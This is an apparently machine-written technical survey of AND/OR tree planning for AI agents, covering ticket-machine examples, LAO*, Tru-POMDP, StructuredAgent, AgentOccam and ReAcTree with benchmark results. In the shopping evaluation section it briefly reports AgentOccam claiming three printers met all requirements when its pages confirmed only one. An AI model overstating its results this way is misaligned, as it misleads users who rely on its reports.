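3. Test sweetness before those three, because 0.3 is slightly more than 0.608 ÷ 2.04 = 0.298.

The average cost is 1 + 0.7 × 2.04 = 2.428.

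A better strategy tests for cereal first. If the food contains cereal, the strategy tests for milk next, and then for sweetness if there is no milk. If the food doesn't contain cereal, it tests for sweetness, then fruit, then milk. The average cost is 2.392, which is lower than the rule's because each test depends on the last result, whereas the rule finishes one subtree before moving to another.

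The difference here is under 2%. Greiner and colleagues proved that the rule gives the best strategy for trees with at most two layers of AND and OR nodes, which includes a choice between several plans, each with a simple list of parts. For some deeper trees with n tests, though, the rule's cost can be almost n times the best cost. Geiger and Barnett also show that the best order can depend on earlier results, and note that Slagle, who wrote SAINT, published a method in 1964 for building such strategies.

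All of this assumes that the tests are independent. If their results are correlated, finding the optimal strategy is NP-hard. An agent usually has only rough guesses for the probabilities, so the simple ratio is a reasonable way to order a short list of alternatives, and there is little reason to compute an elaborate strategy from the same guesses.

### AND nodes for the outcomes of an action

A fallback works only if the agent knows what to do after each result. Planners for uncertain outcomes therefore use AND nodes differently. An OR node is a situation in which the agent chooses an action, and an AND node is an action with several possible outcomes. The agent can't choose which outcome occurs, so the plan must cover all of them.

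Suppose the traveller is at the station without a ticket. The ticket machine takes 2 minutes and works half the time. When it fails, it returns her money. The counter takes 5 minutes and always works.

- At the station without a ticket (OR)
  - Use the machine (AND)
    - It prints a ticket (done)
    - It returns the money (OR)
      - Go to the counter (action)
  - Go to the counter (action)

A solution tree has the same form as before, but it now represents a *conditional plan*, such as using the machine and then going to the counter if the machine returns the money.

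The costs also combine differently. At an AND node for parts, the agent carries out every child, so the program adds their costs. At an AND node for outcomes, only one child happens, so the program averages their costs, weighted by probability. Using the machine takes an average of 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 minutes, which is less than going straight to the counter. If the program added the outcomes instead, it would get 2 + 0 + 5 = 7 minutes and wrongly reject the machine. A tree that contains both kinds of AND node therefore has to label them.

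Planning for every outcome takes a lot of computation when the plan is long. With two outcomes per action, a 12-step conditional plan can have 2¹², or 4,096, endings, and on the web nobody could list every outcome. An agent can instead plan for the likely outcomes and make a new plan if something else happens. Lobo and colleagues' agent uses AND nodes only for the parts of a task and deals with each outcome after it occurs.

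### Plans with loops

When the machine returns her money, the traveller is back where she started, so she could try again. Let V be the average number of minutes it takes to keep trying until the machine works. Each attempt takes 2 minutes and fails half the time, so V = 2 + 0.5V, which gives V = 4. On average, this is faster than switching to the counter after one failure.

This plan contains a loop, since one outcome of using the machine leads back to the original situation. Each pass has a chance of leaving the loop, unlike needing a car to fetch a car. But AO* can't evaluate the plan, because it computes values from the bottom of the graph to the top, and here the value at the top depends on itself.

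LAO*, an extension of AO* by Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein, solves this problem. It chooses what to expand as AO* does, but then recomputes the values repeatedly until they settle. The estimated value of using the machine starts at 0 and rises to 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on toward 4. If the estimates are never too high, LAO* finds the plan with the lowest average cost, often without examining situations that a good plan would never reach.

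The loop is a good plan only if each attempt has an independent chance of success. Suppose instead that half of all ticket machines are broken for the whole day and the rest always work. The first attempt still succeeds half the time, but a traveller who keeps trying a broken machine will never leave. Trying once and then going to the counter takes 4.5 minutes on average under either assumption. To choose between the two plans, she has to consider whether the machine is broken, which she can't see.

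### Planning with hidden information

A planner can handle hidden facts by keeping a *belief*, which is a list of possible situations with a probability for each. Before using the machine, the traveller assigns equal probability to "working" and "broken". After one failure, she knows it is broken. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which normally requires a complete list of the possible states, actions and observations.

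*Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to fill in these lists as the agent goes along. The agent is a simulated household robot that receives vague instructions such as "prepare the kitchen for a party". It doesn't know which objects the person wants, where they should go, or which closed cupboards contain them. It can open a container, pick up an object or put one down, and it moves to the right place when necessary.

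The program, Tru-POMDP, queries the model in three stages:

1. Which sets of objects might the person want?
2. Where should each object in a set go?
3. Where might each object that the robot can't see be now?

The answers form a tree of hypotheses, and each path through it describes one possible situation. The program weights each path by multiplying the model's confidence scores along it. For example, if the model gives 0.6 to "cups and snacks" and 0.8 to the cups being in the cupboard, that path has a weight of 0.48. The program then scales the weights to add up to 1.

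After each action, the program removes every hypothesis that conflicts with what the robot sees. Suppose the hypothesis that the cups are in the cupboard has a weight of 0.8, and the hypothesis that they are in a drawer has 0.2. If the robot opens the cupboard and finds no cups, only 0.2 of the weight remains. This is below the program's threshold of 0.3, so it prompts the model for new hypotheses based on past actions and observations, and assigns them the missing 0.8.

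The belief also determines which actions the planner considers. The planner can have the robot open any closed container, pick up any visible object that appears in a hypothesis, or put the object it is holding in any open place. This keeps the list short enough to search, even though a kitchen could in principle contain any object. However, if the model's hypotheses never include candles, the robot never considers picking them up.

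Tru-POMDP then searches a tree that alternates between actions and observations, as in the ticket-machine example. It carries out only the best first action, observes the result and plans again. It estimates the value of an unfinished branch by simulating a simple set of rules that a language model wrote once as code, so it doesn't call the model during the search.

### How well Tru-POMDP worked

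Tang and colleagues tested Tru-POMDP with GPT-4.1 on 300 tasks in five kitchen layouts, with up to 29 closed places to look in. Each task required the robot to move two to eight objects. Tru-POMDP had higher success rates than all the alternatives and used the fewest tokens.

Two of the alternatives, ReAct and Reflexion, let the model choose each action directly from the current observation and feedback. On tasks with three or more target objects, they succeeded less than 20% of the time. Adding a detailed task description to their prompts raised this to about 40%, so a good part of their failures came from a lack of instructions. A third alternative, LLM-MCTS, calls the model repeatedly during its tree search and exceeded the ten-minute limit on every task.

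Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the program one at a time:

- **No tree search.** The model saw the whole belief and picked the next action itself. This version had the lowest success rate.
- **One hypothesis.** The program planned for the most likely situation only. It did much worse, because it couldn't recover when that hypothesis was wrong.
- **No stages.** The model wrote complete hypotheses in a single answer. This was worse than keeping only one hypothesis.
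- **No memory of the belief.** The program asked for new hypotheses after every action. Planning took up to three times as long, and the success rate fell on the hardest tasks.

These results are good evidence that a planner should track several possibilities and search over them explicitly. They are weaker evidence for the claim about hierarchical planning, because neither of Tru-POMDP's trees breaks a goal into subgoals that the robot works on separately. Its tree of hypotheses divides up the robot's uncertainty, and its search tree contains individual actions. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now, and a newer one might need less help choosing actions.

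The uncertainty in the tests came entirely from vague instructions and closed doors. Every action had its expected effect, and the robot correctly saw everything in an open cupboard. The POMDP model can include failed actions and unreliable sensors, but Tang and colleagues didn't test either. The program also guesses the location of each hidden object separately, so finding the cups doesn't help it find the saucers, even if people usually keep them together.

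## How to carry out a plan while the tree is still growing

Like Tru-POMDP, an agent on the live web has to alternate between planning and acting, because it can't see most of the pages its plan depends on. An agent looking for a well-rated recipe doesn't know which recipes exist until it runs a search. It also can't specify the click that opens one in advance, because the command needs the number of a link on a page that has already loaded.

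The agent can still put "choose a recipe" in its tree as a subgoal and leave the details for later. StructuredAgent, the web agent of Lobo and colleagues, does this by expanding one node at a time and carrying out each action as soon as it reaches it. Part of the tree may therefore be finished while the rest is only a brief description.

### Actions that cannot be undone

An abandoned branch on the web can have lasting effects, unlike a failed proof. Before StructuredAgent tries another alternative at an OR node, it goes back to that node's web address. This restores the page but doesn't necessarily undo what the failed attempt did, so a printer added to the shopping cart is still there.

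*WebOperator* (2025) describes a more careful way to go back. The agent jumps to the nearest earlier page that it can reach by URL, then repeats only the scrolling and form filling needed to rebuild the state it wants. It tries this in a parallel browser tab first, so a failed attempt doesn't disturb the main one. This doesn't help with actions that change stored data, because some of them, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

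*ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about robots. Methods that search over action sequences usually assume that the agent can return to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but not after a real robot has sliced an apple. For the same reason, *AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) objects to web agents that reset a task and try again.

An agent should collect information before it commits to anything. Suppose the traveller needs an €80 non-refundable ticket and a room in Lyon, and there is a 40% chance that no rooms are left. If she buys the ticket first, she wastes an average of 0.4 × €80 = €32. If she checks for a room first, she risks only the time the check takes. The rule for ordering the parts of an AND node gives the same order, as long as the price of the ticket counts as part of the effort.

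Lobo and colleagues recommend that agents outside test environments have a restricted set of actions and ask a person to confirm irreversible steps. They prompt the model to avoid very risky actions, but the tree's nodes aren't labeled to show whether an action is reversible, so the program can't enforce this. Their 60 custom shopping tasks involve only recommendations, so they don't test how the agent would handle a purchase.

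### Who manages the tree

AgentOccam, the main agent that Lobo and colleagues compare with theirs, also has a planning tree, but the language model manages it. Besides clicking and typing, the model can choose *branch*, which adds subgoals under the current one, or *prune*, which gives up on the current subgoal. AgentOccam also uses the tree to shorten the prompt by leaving out steps that belonged to earlier subgoals.

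Much of AgentOccam's design simplifies the agent's task. Yang and colleagues removed actions that models often misuse, such as scrolling and hovering, and stripped repetitive text from the pages. They tested the agent on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. All the changes together raised the success rate by 26.6 percentage points over a similar plain agent, a relative gain of 161%. That implies a rise from about 16.5% to 43%.

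StructuredAgent leaves the tree to an ordinary program. The program decides which node comes next, records what has succeeded, limits the number of repairs and passes failures upward. It calls the language model for five specific jobs, which Lobo and colleagues call operators:

| Operator | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Node expansion | Decides whether a node is an AND node, an OR node or an action, then lists its children or writes the browser command |
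| Observation summarizer | Summarises the new page after an action, and updates the notes and the progress report |
| Global tree update | Prunes branches that are now irrelevant or duplicated, and rewords others |
| Node completion check | Judges whether a node has met its objective |
| Node repair | Adds or removes children of a failed node, or gives up on it |

The summaries are necessary because the model can't reread every page at every step when a single page can exceed 20,000 tokens. An earlier version of the agent, in *Hierarchical Planning Agent for Web-Browsing Tasks*, also had a structured memory, a table of candidate solutions. In one example, the agent needs a projector and a screen for under $500. The table records that a $420 projector meets every requirement except the screen, and that adding an 80-inch screen brings the total to $445. This helps with a shared budget, which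 the tree alone doesn't represent.

The program stores the untried alternatives, so the agent can't lose track of them. The quality of the subgoals still depends on the model.

### The stack and the revision limit

The program works depth-first. It keeps its pending nodes on a *stack*, a list in which the most recently added item comes first. Each node on the stack is in one of three states:

- *Entering*: the node still needs work. The program expands it, or carries it out if it is an action.
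- *Exiting*: the node's children have had their turn, and the program checks whether the node has succeeded.
- *Failed*: the program has to repair the node, try an alternative or give up.

When the program expands an AND node, it puts the node back on the stack marked "exiting" and puts all the children above it marked "entering". It therefore works through the children before returning to the parent. For an OR node, it adds only the untried child with the highest score.

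If an action fails, the program prunes it. At an OR node, the program moves to the next alternative, and if none is left, it prompts the model for new ones. At an AND node with ordered children, it deletes the remaining children, since the plan can't work in its current form. If at least one child has succeeded, the model judges whether the node has met its objective anyway. If not, the model tries to repair the node.

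Each node has a limit on the number of revisions. Once a node reaches that limit, the program prunes it and everything below it, then passes the failure to the parent, which may have another alternative or some revisions left. If the root has neither, the task has failed. Without a limit, the agent might repair the same node forever, because a language model can always propose another revision.

### The recipe search, step by step

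The table uses the earlier task of finding a vegan brownie recipe rated at least four. "Root" is the whole task, and "Search", "Choose" and "Note" are its three parts. The item to process next is listed first.

| Step | What the program does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expands the root into three ordered parts | Search (entering), Choose (entering), Note (entering), Root (exiting) |
| 2 | Types the query | Choose (entering), Note (entering), Root (exiting) |
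| 3 | Expands "Choose" into Recipe A, with a score of 1.0, and Recipe B, with 0.95 | Recipe A (entering), Choose (exiting), Note (entering), Root (exiting) |
| 4 | Opens Recipe A | Choose (exiting), Note (entering), Root (exiting) |
| 5 | Marks "Choose" as solved | Note (entering), Root (exiting) |
| 6 | Writes down the recipe | Root (exiting) |
| 7 | Checks the whole task and stops | Empty |

A poor choice of recipe could go unnoticed until step 7. "Recipe A" is a single click, and an action counts as successful if the browser carries it out, so the click succeeds whether the recipe is rated 4.6 or 3.2. In the written trace, the model confirms at step 5 that the choice meets its objective, but the pseudocode for OR nodes contains no such check. Lobo and colleagues also found the check on completed AND nodes too strict in practice, so they apply it only at the root.

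The check at the root is more thorough, because the model has to compare every recommended item with every stated requirement. If the root has already reached its revision limit, the program skips this check and accepts the task as complete once all the root's children have succeeded.

### When both recipes fail

Now suppose that neither recipe page will open. The first three steps are the same, and the search continues like this:

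| Step | What the program does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fails to open Recipe A and prunes it | Choose (exiting), Note (entering), Root (exiting) |
| 5 | Finds that "Choose" has no solved child | Choose (failed), Note (entering), Root (exiting) |
| 6 | Selects Recipe B and returns to the results page | Recipe B (entering), Choose (exiting), Note (entering), Root (exiting) |
| 7 | Fails to open Recipe B, and finds "Choose" unsolved again | Choose (failed), Note (entering), Root (exiting) |
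| 8 | Prompts the model for another recipe, gets none, prunes "Choose" and deletes "Note" | Root (exiting) |
| 9 | Finds the root unsolved | Root (failed) |
| 10 | Prompts the model to repair the root, which gets new children | Root (entering) |

With a third recipe at step 8, the program could have fixed the problem within "Choose" without changing anything else. The repair at step 10 has to replace more of the plan. The model might add a search for "vegan brownies", a choice among the new results and a new note. The original search stays in the tree as a success, and the program doesn't return to it.

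### Correcting a plan by hand

A person can also repair the tree. In an example from Lobo and colleagues, an agent had to find driving directions from the home city of the team that won the Super Bowl in 1980 to that of the 1991 winner. The agent planned a route from Pittsburgh to Washington without looking up either winner. A person who reads the plan before the agent acts can see that the lookup is missing.

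In the example, the person adds three subgoals: look up the 1980 champion and its city, do the same for 1991, and return to the map. The agent then finds that the New York Giants won in 1991 and gives a route of 599 km from Pittsburgh to East Rutherford, New Jersey. The person only had to know that the agent should have checked, not the answer itself. This illustration isn't an experiment, so it doesn't show how often people would notice such mistakes, or how much time they would spend reading plans that were already correct.

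### How well StructuredAgent did

The table compares the percentage of tasks each agent completed. WebVoyager is a set of tasks on real websites. For the Amazon and WebVoyager tasks, the figures are averages over three language-model judges.

| Tasks | Model | StructuredAgent | AgentOccam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (630) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 46 |
| WebArena-Verified Hard (255) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.7 | 27.8 |
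| Part of WebArena (281) | Kimi-K2 | 40.1 | 39.9 |
| Amazon shopping (100) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.7 | 44.7 |
| Harder Amazon shopping (60) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.7 | 38.9 |
| Other WebVoyager tasks (89) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 78 | about 80 |

On the 630 WebArena tasks, StructuredAgent's lead over AgentOccam came entirely from the shop (53% to 38%) and the forum (73% to 60%). AgentOccam was one percentage point ahead on both the map and GitLab, a code-sharing site. Lobo and colleagues explain that planning helps most with complex tasks, and that the map and GitLab tasks involve simpler navigation.

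The hard set doesn't fit this explanation well. StructuredAgent solved 91 of those tasks and AgentOccam 71, and 12 of the 20 extra successes were on GitLab. This time, Lobo and colleagues describe GitLab as one of the two sites with the most complex workflows. The hard GitLab tasks may well be more complex than the average one, but an explanation that changes with the result isn't strong evidence. The statistical evidence for the overall lead on the hard set is also only moderate, because the reported p-value of 0.037 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it.

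Neither agent solved any of the 48 multi-site tasks in the hard set, even though such tasks seem to split naturally into subgoals. With Kimi-K2, StructuredAgent led on shopping but not overall. Lobo and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker decompositions and rankings. Kimi-K2 is the only non-Claude model they used to run the agent in these comparisons, so the results don't support their conclusion that StructuredAgent consistently does better across model families.

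The shopping results depend heavily on who judges them. On the 60 harder Amazon tasks, a human annotator counted 34 successes for StructuredAgent and 33 for AgentOccam, but all three language-model judges scored AgentOccam slightly higher on the average share of requirements met. The annotator also made mistakes. In one task, AgentOccam recommended three printers and said that all met the requirements, although the pages it had read confirmed this for only one. StructuredAgent reported that none of its printers fully qualified. The annotator accepted AgentOccam's answer and rejected StructuredAgent's, while the automated judge rejected both.

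The models are also old. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. A newer model might produce better decompositions, which would help StructuredAgent. It might also keep track of a long task without a separate program, which would make StructuredAgent less useful. The published comparisons can't show which effect is larger.

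### Repair or alternatives?

StructuredAgent can recover from a failure by repairing the failed node or by moving to an alternative already listed at an OR node. Lobo and colleagues tested these two methods by turning off one or both, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. They ran each version on 40 easier and 60 harder Amazon tasks, with Gemini and Claude Opus as judges.

| | Both | Repair only | Alternatives only | Neither |
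|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks solved, Gemini as judge (%) | 68.3 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 |
| Easier tasks solved, Opus as judge (%) | 67.5 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Harder tasks solved, Gemini as judge (%) | 38.3 | 35.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Harder tasks solved, Opus as judge (%) | 14.5 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| OR nodes per harder task | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Browser actions per harder task | 43 | 46 | 11 | 12 |

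Adding repair raised the score in every row, with or without alternatives. On the harder tasks, 37% of the full agent's repair attempts succeeded, and 95% of its planned nodes stayed in the tree. Repair therefore usually changed a small part of the plan instead of replacing it.

Adding alternatives had no consistent effect. With repair on, it raised the score in two rows and lowered it in two. Without repair, the differences were small and also went both ways. The figures support a benefit from repair only. Lobo and colleagues say in their discussion that alternatives alone gave no reliable benefit, but they conclude that the ablation confirms complementary benefits from both mechanisms.

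The agent hardly ever created alternatives, so this doesn't show that they are useless. The full version averaged 0.6 OR nodes and 6.1 AND nodes per harder task. The prompt may be partly responsible, because one of its examples of an AND node includes the step "Check page 2 if first recipe doesn't meet criteria", which is an alternative. A model that follows this example will write alternatives as steps in a sequence.

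The model can also make the opposite mistake. In a tree printed by Lobo and colleagues, the agent has to find pink, green and peach purses. It makes the three searches alternatives under one OR node, so the node counts as solved after the peach search alone. The agent makes up for the error by looking for the other two colours later, under a different node, but by then the tree contains several near-identical searches for peach purses.

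The ablation also does not show why repair helps. Agents with repair took about four times as many browser actions on the harder tasks, so some of the gain may come from the extra actions. A fairer comparison would let the version without repair start a new plan each time it failed, until it had used the same number of actions. If repair still did better, the advantage would come from keeping the parts of the plan that worked.

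### Finding the cause of a failure

A tree that records the status of every node might also make failures easier to diagnose. Lobo and colleagues tested this on 15 Amazon tasks that both StructuredAgent and AgentOccam had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 read the complete record of each run and wrote a diagnosis. StructuredAgent's records included its tree, while AgentOccam's had only its steps and notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the two diagnoses for each task without knowing which agent each one was about.

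Leaving out ties, the judges preferred StructuredAgent's diagnosis 78.5% of the time. Their preference was strongest on how precisely the diagnosis located the failure, at 90.1%. This makes sense because a node marked "failed" shows where to look.

Lobo and colleagues report p-values as low as p < 10⁻³⁶, but they calculated these by treating hundreds of verdicts on the same 15 tasks as independent. If we count each task once and suppose that StructuredAgent won 12 of the 15, chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 2% of the time. That would still be reasonable evidence, though far weaker than they report.

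The two agents also failed in different ways, and StructuredAgent's failures may have been easier to explain. Diagnosing the same StructuredAgent runs with and without the tree would remove this problem. Researchers could also apply each suggested fix and see whether the agent then succeeds.

### A separate agent for each subgoal

ReAcTree, the system of Choi and colleagues, also grows its tree while acting, but it gives each subgoal its own language-model agent, with its own instructions and running history. An agent can think, act or expand the tree. To expand it, the agent lists subgoals, chooses how to combine them, and assigns each one to a new agent.

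The ways of combining subgoals come from *behaviour trees*. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) describes these as controllers for robots and game characters. A behaviour tree maps the state of the world to an action. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (2020) explains that the root sends out signals called ticks, which the inner nodes pass down to the leaves. The leaves check conditions, such as "Has low health?", or carry out actions, such as "Find aid".

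ReAcTree uses three kinds of inner node:

| Node | How it runs its children | When it succeeds | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | In order, stopping at the first failure | All succeed | Ordered AND node |
| Fallback, or selector | In order, stopping at the first success | One succeeds | OR node |
| Parallel | All of them, whatever happens | Most succeed | None |

Despite its name, the parallel node runs its children one after another. It suits independent subgoals, because a failure to find the juice doesn't stop the robot from looking for the wine. But it needs only a majority of its children to succeed, while an AND node needs all of them. If the robot has to put three things on a table and places only two, the parallel node still returns success.

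A behaviour tree normally sends its ticks repeatedly, so a robot can switch to another action when conditions change, but ReAcTree runs each node only once. In Choi and colleagues' pseudocode, an agent finishes as soon as its subgoals do and passes on their result, so it cannot examine what went wrong and write better subgoals. ReAcTree therefore has no equivalent of StructuredAgent's repair step, which Choi and colleagues list as a limitation.

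In one example, a simulated household robot has to put wine and juice on the coffee table. ReAcTree treats these as two parallel subgoals. To find the wine, it creates a fallback node with the kitchen, living room and bedroom as alternatives, and finds it in the bedroom. ReAct, the flat agent in the comparison, never leaves the kitchen.

### How well ReAcTree did

Choi and colleagues tested ReAcTree on WAH-NL, a set of 100 household tasks that often involve several rooms. Both agents could retrieve examples from earlier tasks and look up where they had last seen an object. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

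| Model | ReAct | ReAcTree |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31 | 61 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 33 | 58 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 33 | 49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13 | 37 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 16 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 15 |

ReAcTree did better with every model, and the smallest Qwen model with a tree beat the largest without one. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't show how much a current model would gain. The advantage was smaller on ALFRED, a set of shorter tasks in a single room. In rooms that didn't appear in the training data, ReAcTree solved 39.8% of the tasks and ReAct 39.1% when both used Qwen 2.5 72B, although the gap was about eight percentage points with the 7B model.

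Some of the gain depends on memory. Without the record of where objects are, ReAcTree with LLaMA 3.1 70B scored 32% and ReAct 30%. When Choi and colleagues also removed the retrieved examples, leaving one fixed example for every task, ReAcTree with Qwen 2.5 72B still beat ReAct, 31% to 13%. With the 7B model it did worse, 2% to 7%. A tree seems to help only if the model can follow the more complicated instructions it requires. StructuredAgent's advantage similarly disappeared with Kimi-K2.

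Choi and colleagues also removed the node types one at a time:

| Node types available | Qwen 2.5 72B | LLaMA 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | LLaMA 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence, fallback and parallel | 61 | 58 | 37 | 30 |
| Sequence and fallback | 61 | 58 | 38 | 28 |
| Sequence only | 46 | 36 | 15 | 18 |

Parallel nodes made almost no difference, but removing fallback nodes lowered performance by 10 to 23 points. This looks like the opposite of StructuredAgent's result, in which alternatives had no clear effect. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. A missing object could be in any of a few rooms, so the alternatives are easy to list in advance, and looking in the wrong room does no harm. On a shopping site, the agent often learns what its alternatives are only after a search has failed.

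StructuredAgent can request a new approach after a failure, so it relies less on alternatives prepared in advance. ReAcTree can't revise its subgoals, so without fallback nodes, one failed subgoal can end the whole sequence. In both systems, the agent does much better when a failed subgoal leads to another attempt instead of ending the plan.

The extra attempts take time. On 19 tasks that both agents solved with LLaMA 3.1 70B, ReAcTree took an average of 199 seconds and ReAct took 109. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of decisions, but ReAcTree took 82% longer while making only 25% more decisions, so each decision was also slower on average. One possible reason is that every new agent starts with a new prompt, which the computer has to process from the beginning.

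Choi and colleagues also examined 39 tasks that ReAcTree failed with Qwen 2.5 72B. Thirteen failures came from poor searching, 12 from mistakes in carrying out a subgoal, such as confusing two objects, and 10 from vague instructions. Only four came from missing or incorrect subgoals, so better decompositions would have fixed few of these failures directly. A repair step might have helped with more of them, because in six of the search failures the agent had left out places to search and could have added them.

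## How to tell whether a task needs an explicit tree

Better subgoals would have directly fixed few of ReAcTree's failures, so it makes sense to check whether subgoals are the problem before building a tree. Two simpler options are a flat agent with no tree and a list of subgoals, which is a single AND node with ordered children. A full AND/OR tree adds nested subgoals and fallback alternatives.

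### The case against explicit trees

A capable model may not need an explicit tree. It can plan in its own reasoning, notice that a step has failed and think of another approach, all in one conversation. Numina-Lean-Agent, for example, solved every problem in the 2025 Putnam competition without a graph like LEAP's. A tree run by a separate program also limits when the model can reconsider, which may delay a change of plan.

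Trees also need extra model calls. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with nested subgoals generally used more tokens than flat ones, mainly because they called the model more often. Extra calls don't always raise the bill, since each call can be shorter. LEVER, for example, cost less than one long conversation.

A bad decomposition near the root can do more damage than a bad action, because the agent may use its whole budget on subgoals that don't help. Suppose a flat agent succeeds at 50% of a type of task. With a tree, it succeeds 70% of the time if the first decomposition is sound and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the first decomposition is sound with probability q, the tree succeeds with probability 0.7q + 0.1(1 − q), which is more than 0.5 only if q is above two-thirds. If repair raises the 10% to 40%, q only has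 to be above one-third.

Kumar, Khatri and Karande (2026), in *Think Hierarchically, Act Optimally*, argue that ReAcTree has this weakness because it commits to one decomposition at each node. Their program keeps ReAcTree's subgoals but uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose actions within each one. On 100 simulated household tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, a flat agent solved 19%, ReAcTree 24%, Monte Carlo tree search without subgoals 28%, and their program 65%.

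The combination still commits to one decomposition, so the gain must come from better actions. It also simulates up to ten steps ahead before acting, and Kumar and colleagues didn't give the other agents as much computation.

### What current agents score

General coding agents are the closest current equivalents of a flat agent. They have no built-in AND/OR tree, though they can write a to-do list. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) tests several of them on a new set of web tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 both solved 62.3%, and OpenCode with Kimi 3.1 Pro solved 60.3%.

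On the original WebArena, the highest scores come from specialised web agents. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists 71.6% for OpAgent with Gemini 3 Pro and 71.2% for ColorBrowserAgent with GPT-5. *WebChallenger* (2026) reports 56.3% using only open models without fine-tuning. StructuredAgent scored 53% on 630 of the 812 tasks, using a much older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

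These scores don't show whether a tree helps, because the models and tasks differ. The software around a model clearly matters. According to the survey, GPT-4o scores 13.1% on WebArena by itself and 54.6% with WebOperator, which can return to earlier pages. WebArena scores rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) attributes much of that progress to designs with a separate planner, executor and memory. But an agent can have all three without an AND/OR tree.

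### Good plans that agents can't carry out

A tree won't help much if the agent already has a good plan and can't carry it out. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested this by giving agents plans based on human annotations for 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5 nano, a small model, completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%.

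The plans had an average of three subgoals. If the subgoals were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would succeed about 73% of the time, since 0.73³ is roughly 0.39. The failures were often basic. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of its jumps to a web address led to pages that didn't exist.

When the models wrote the plans themselves, they rarely left out a necessary step. GPT-5 nano's plans in ordinary language missed only 4.2% of the steps in the human plans, but 29.4% of the steps it wrote matched none of the human ones. That share fell to 15.4% when it wrote the plans in PDDL, a planning language that states preconditions and effects much as STRIPS does. Letting the agent replan once, after it had explored the site, raised its success rate substantially.

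Aghzal and colleagues used GPT-5 nano both to act and to judge the results, and a stronger model might make fewer of these mistakes. Still, the experiment shows why it is worth giving an agent a good plan and testing how it performs before building a system to write plans.

Unreliable steps matter more in longer tasks. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam et al., 2026) tested ten open-weight agents on tasks built from basic skills, such as filtering a list or filling in a form. The agents succeeded at 62% of the tasks that needed one skill, and their success rate on tasks that needed n skills was close to 0.62ⁿ, which is 24% for three skills and 9% for five. If each skill were 90% reliable, a five-skill task would succeed 59% of the time.

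Pham-Dinh and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the individual skills and tested it with and without a planner. The planner was the same model without the extra training. It looked at the page, gave the trained model one instruction, and waited for the result before giving the next. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| | MiniWeb (62) | WebArena-Lite (154) | WebVoyager (536) | Online-Mind2Web (280) |
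|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 38.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 | 17.9 |
| Single agent, trained | 39.2 | 20.3 | 32.8 | 8.6 |
| Planner with untrained executor | 45.2 | 30.7 | 59.9 | 21.8 |
| Planner with trained executor | 58.1 | 36.4 | 65.5 | 33.9 |

Training alone made the agent worse on three of the four tests because the agent tended to stop after one skill. The same training helped on all four when a planner supplied the next instruction. The planner needs extra model calls, so the two setups didn't use equal compute. But the results show that a small model can benefit from a list of subgoals written one at a time, without a tree.

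### Plans that agents don't follow

An agent may also ignore its own plan. Oota and colleagues compared a flat agent, the same agent with a plan in its prompt, and programs that enforced a plan by controlling what the model worked on next. They tested three fairly small or inexpensive models from 2026 and limited each run to 24 actions.

When the plan was only in the prompt, the agent often skipped steps or did them out of order. On household chores (ALFWorld), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and web tasks (Mind2Web), it followed the plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. The abstract gives 22–45%, which leaves out the lowest result. On WebArena, the range was 42% to 68%. Longer plans were harder to follow. On ALFWorld, Gemma 4 followed half of its plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven.

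These percentages are rough. Two people who checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Leaving a plan can also be the right decision, so the success rates are more informative:

| | Flat | Plan in prompt | Enforced list | Nested subgoals | Several plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| WebArena, Qwen 3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 57.7 |
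| WebArena, Gemma 4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 36.4 | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen 3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 49.5 |
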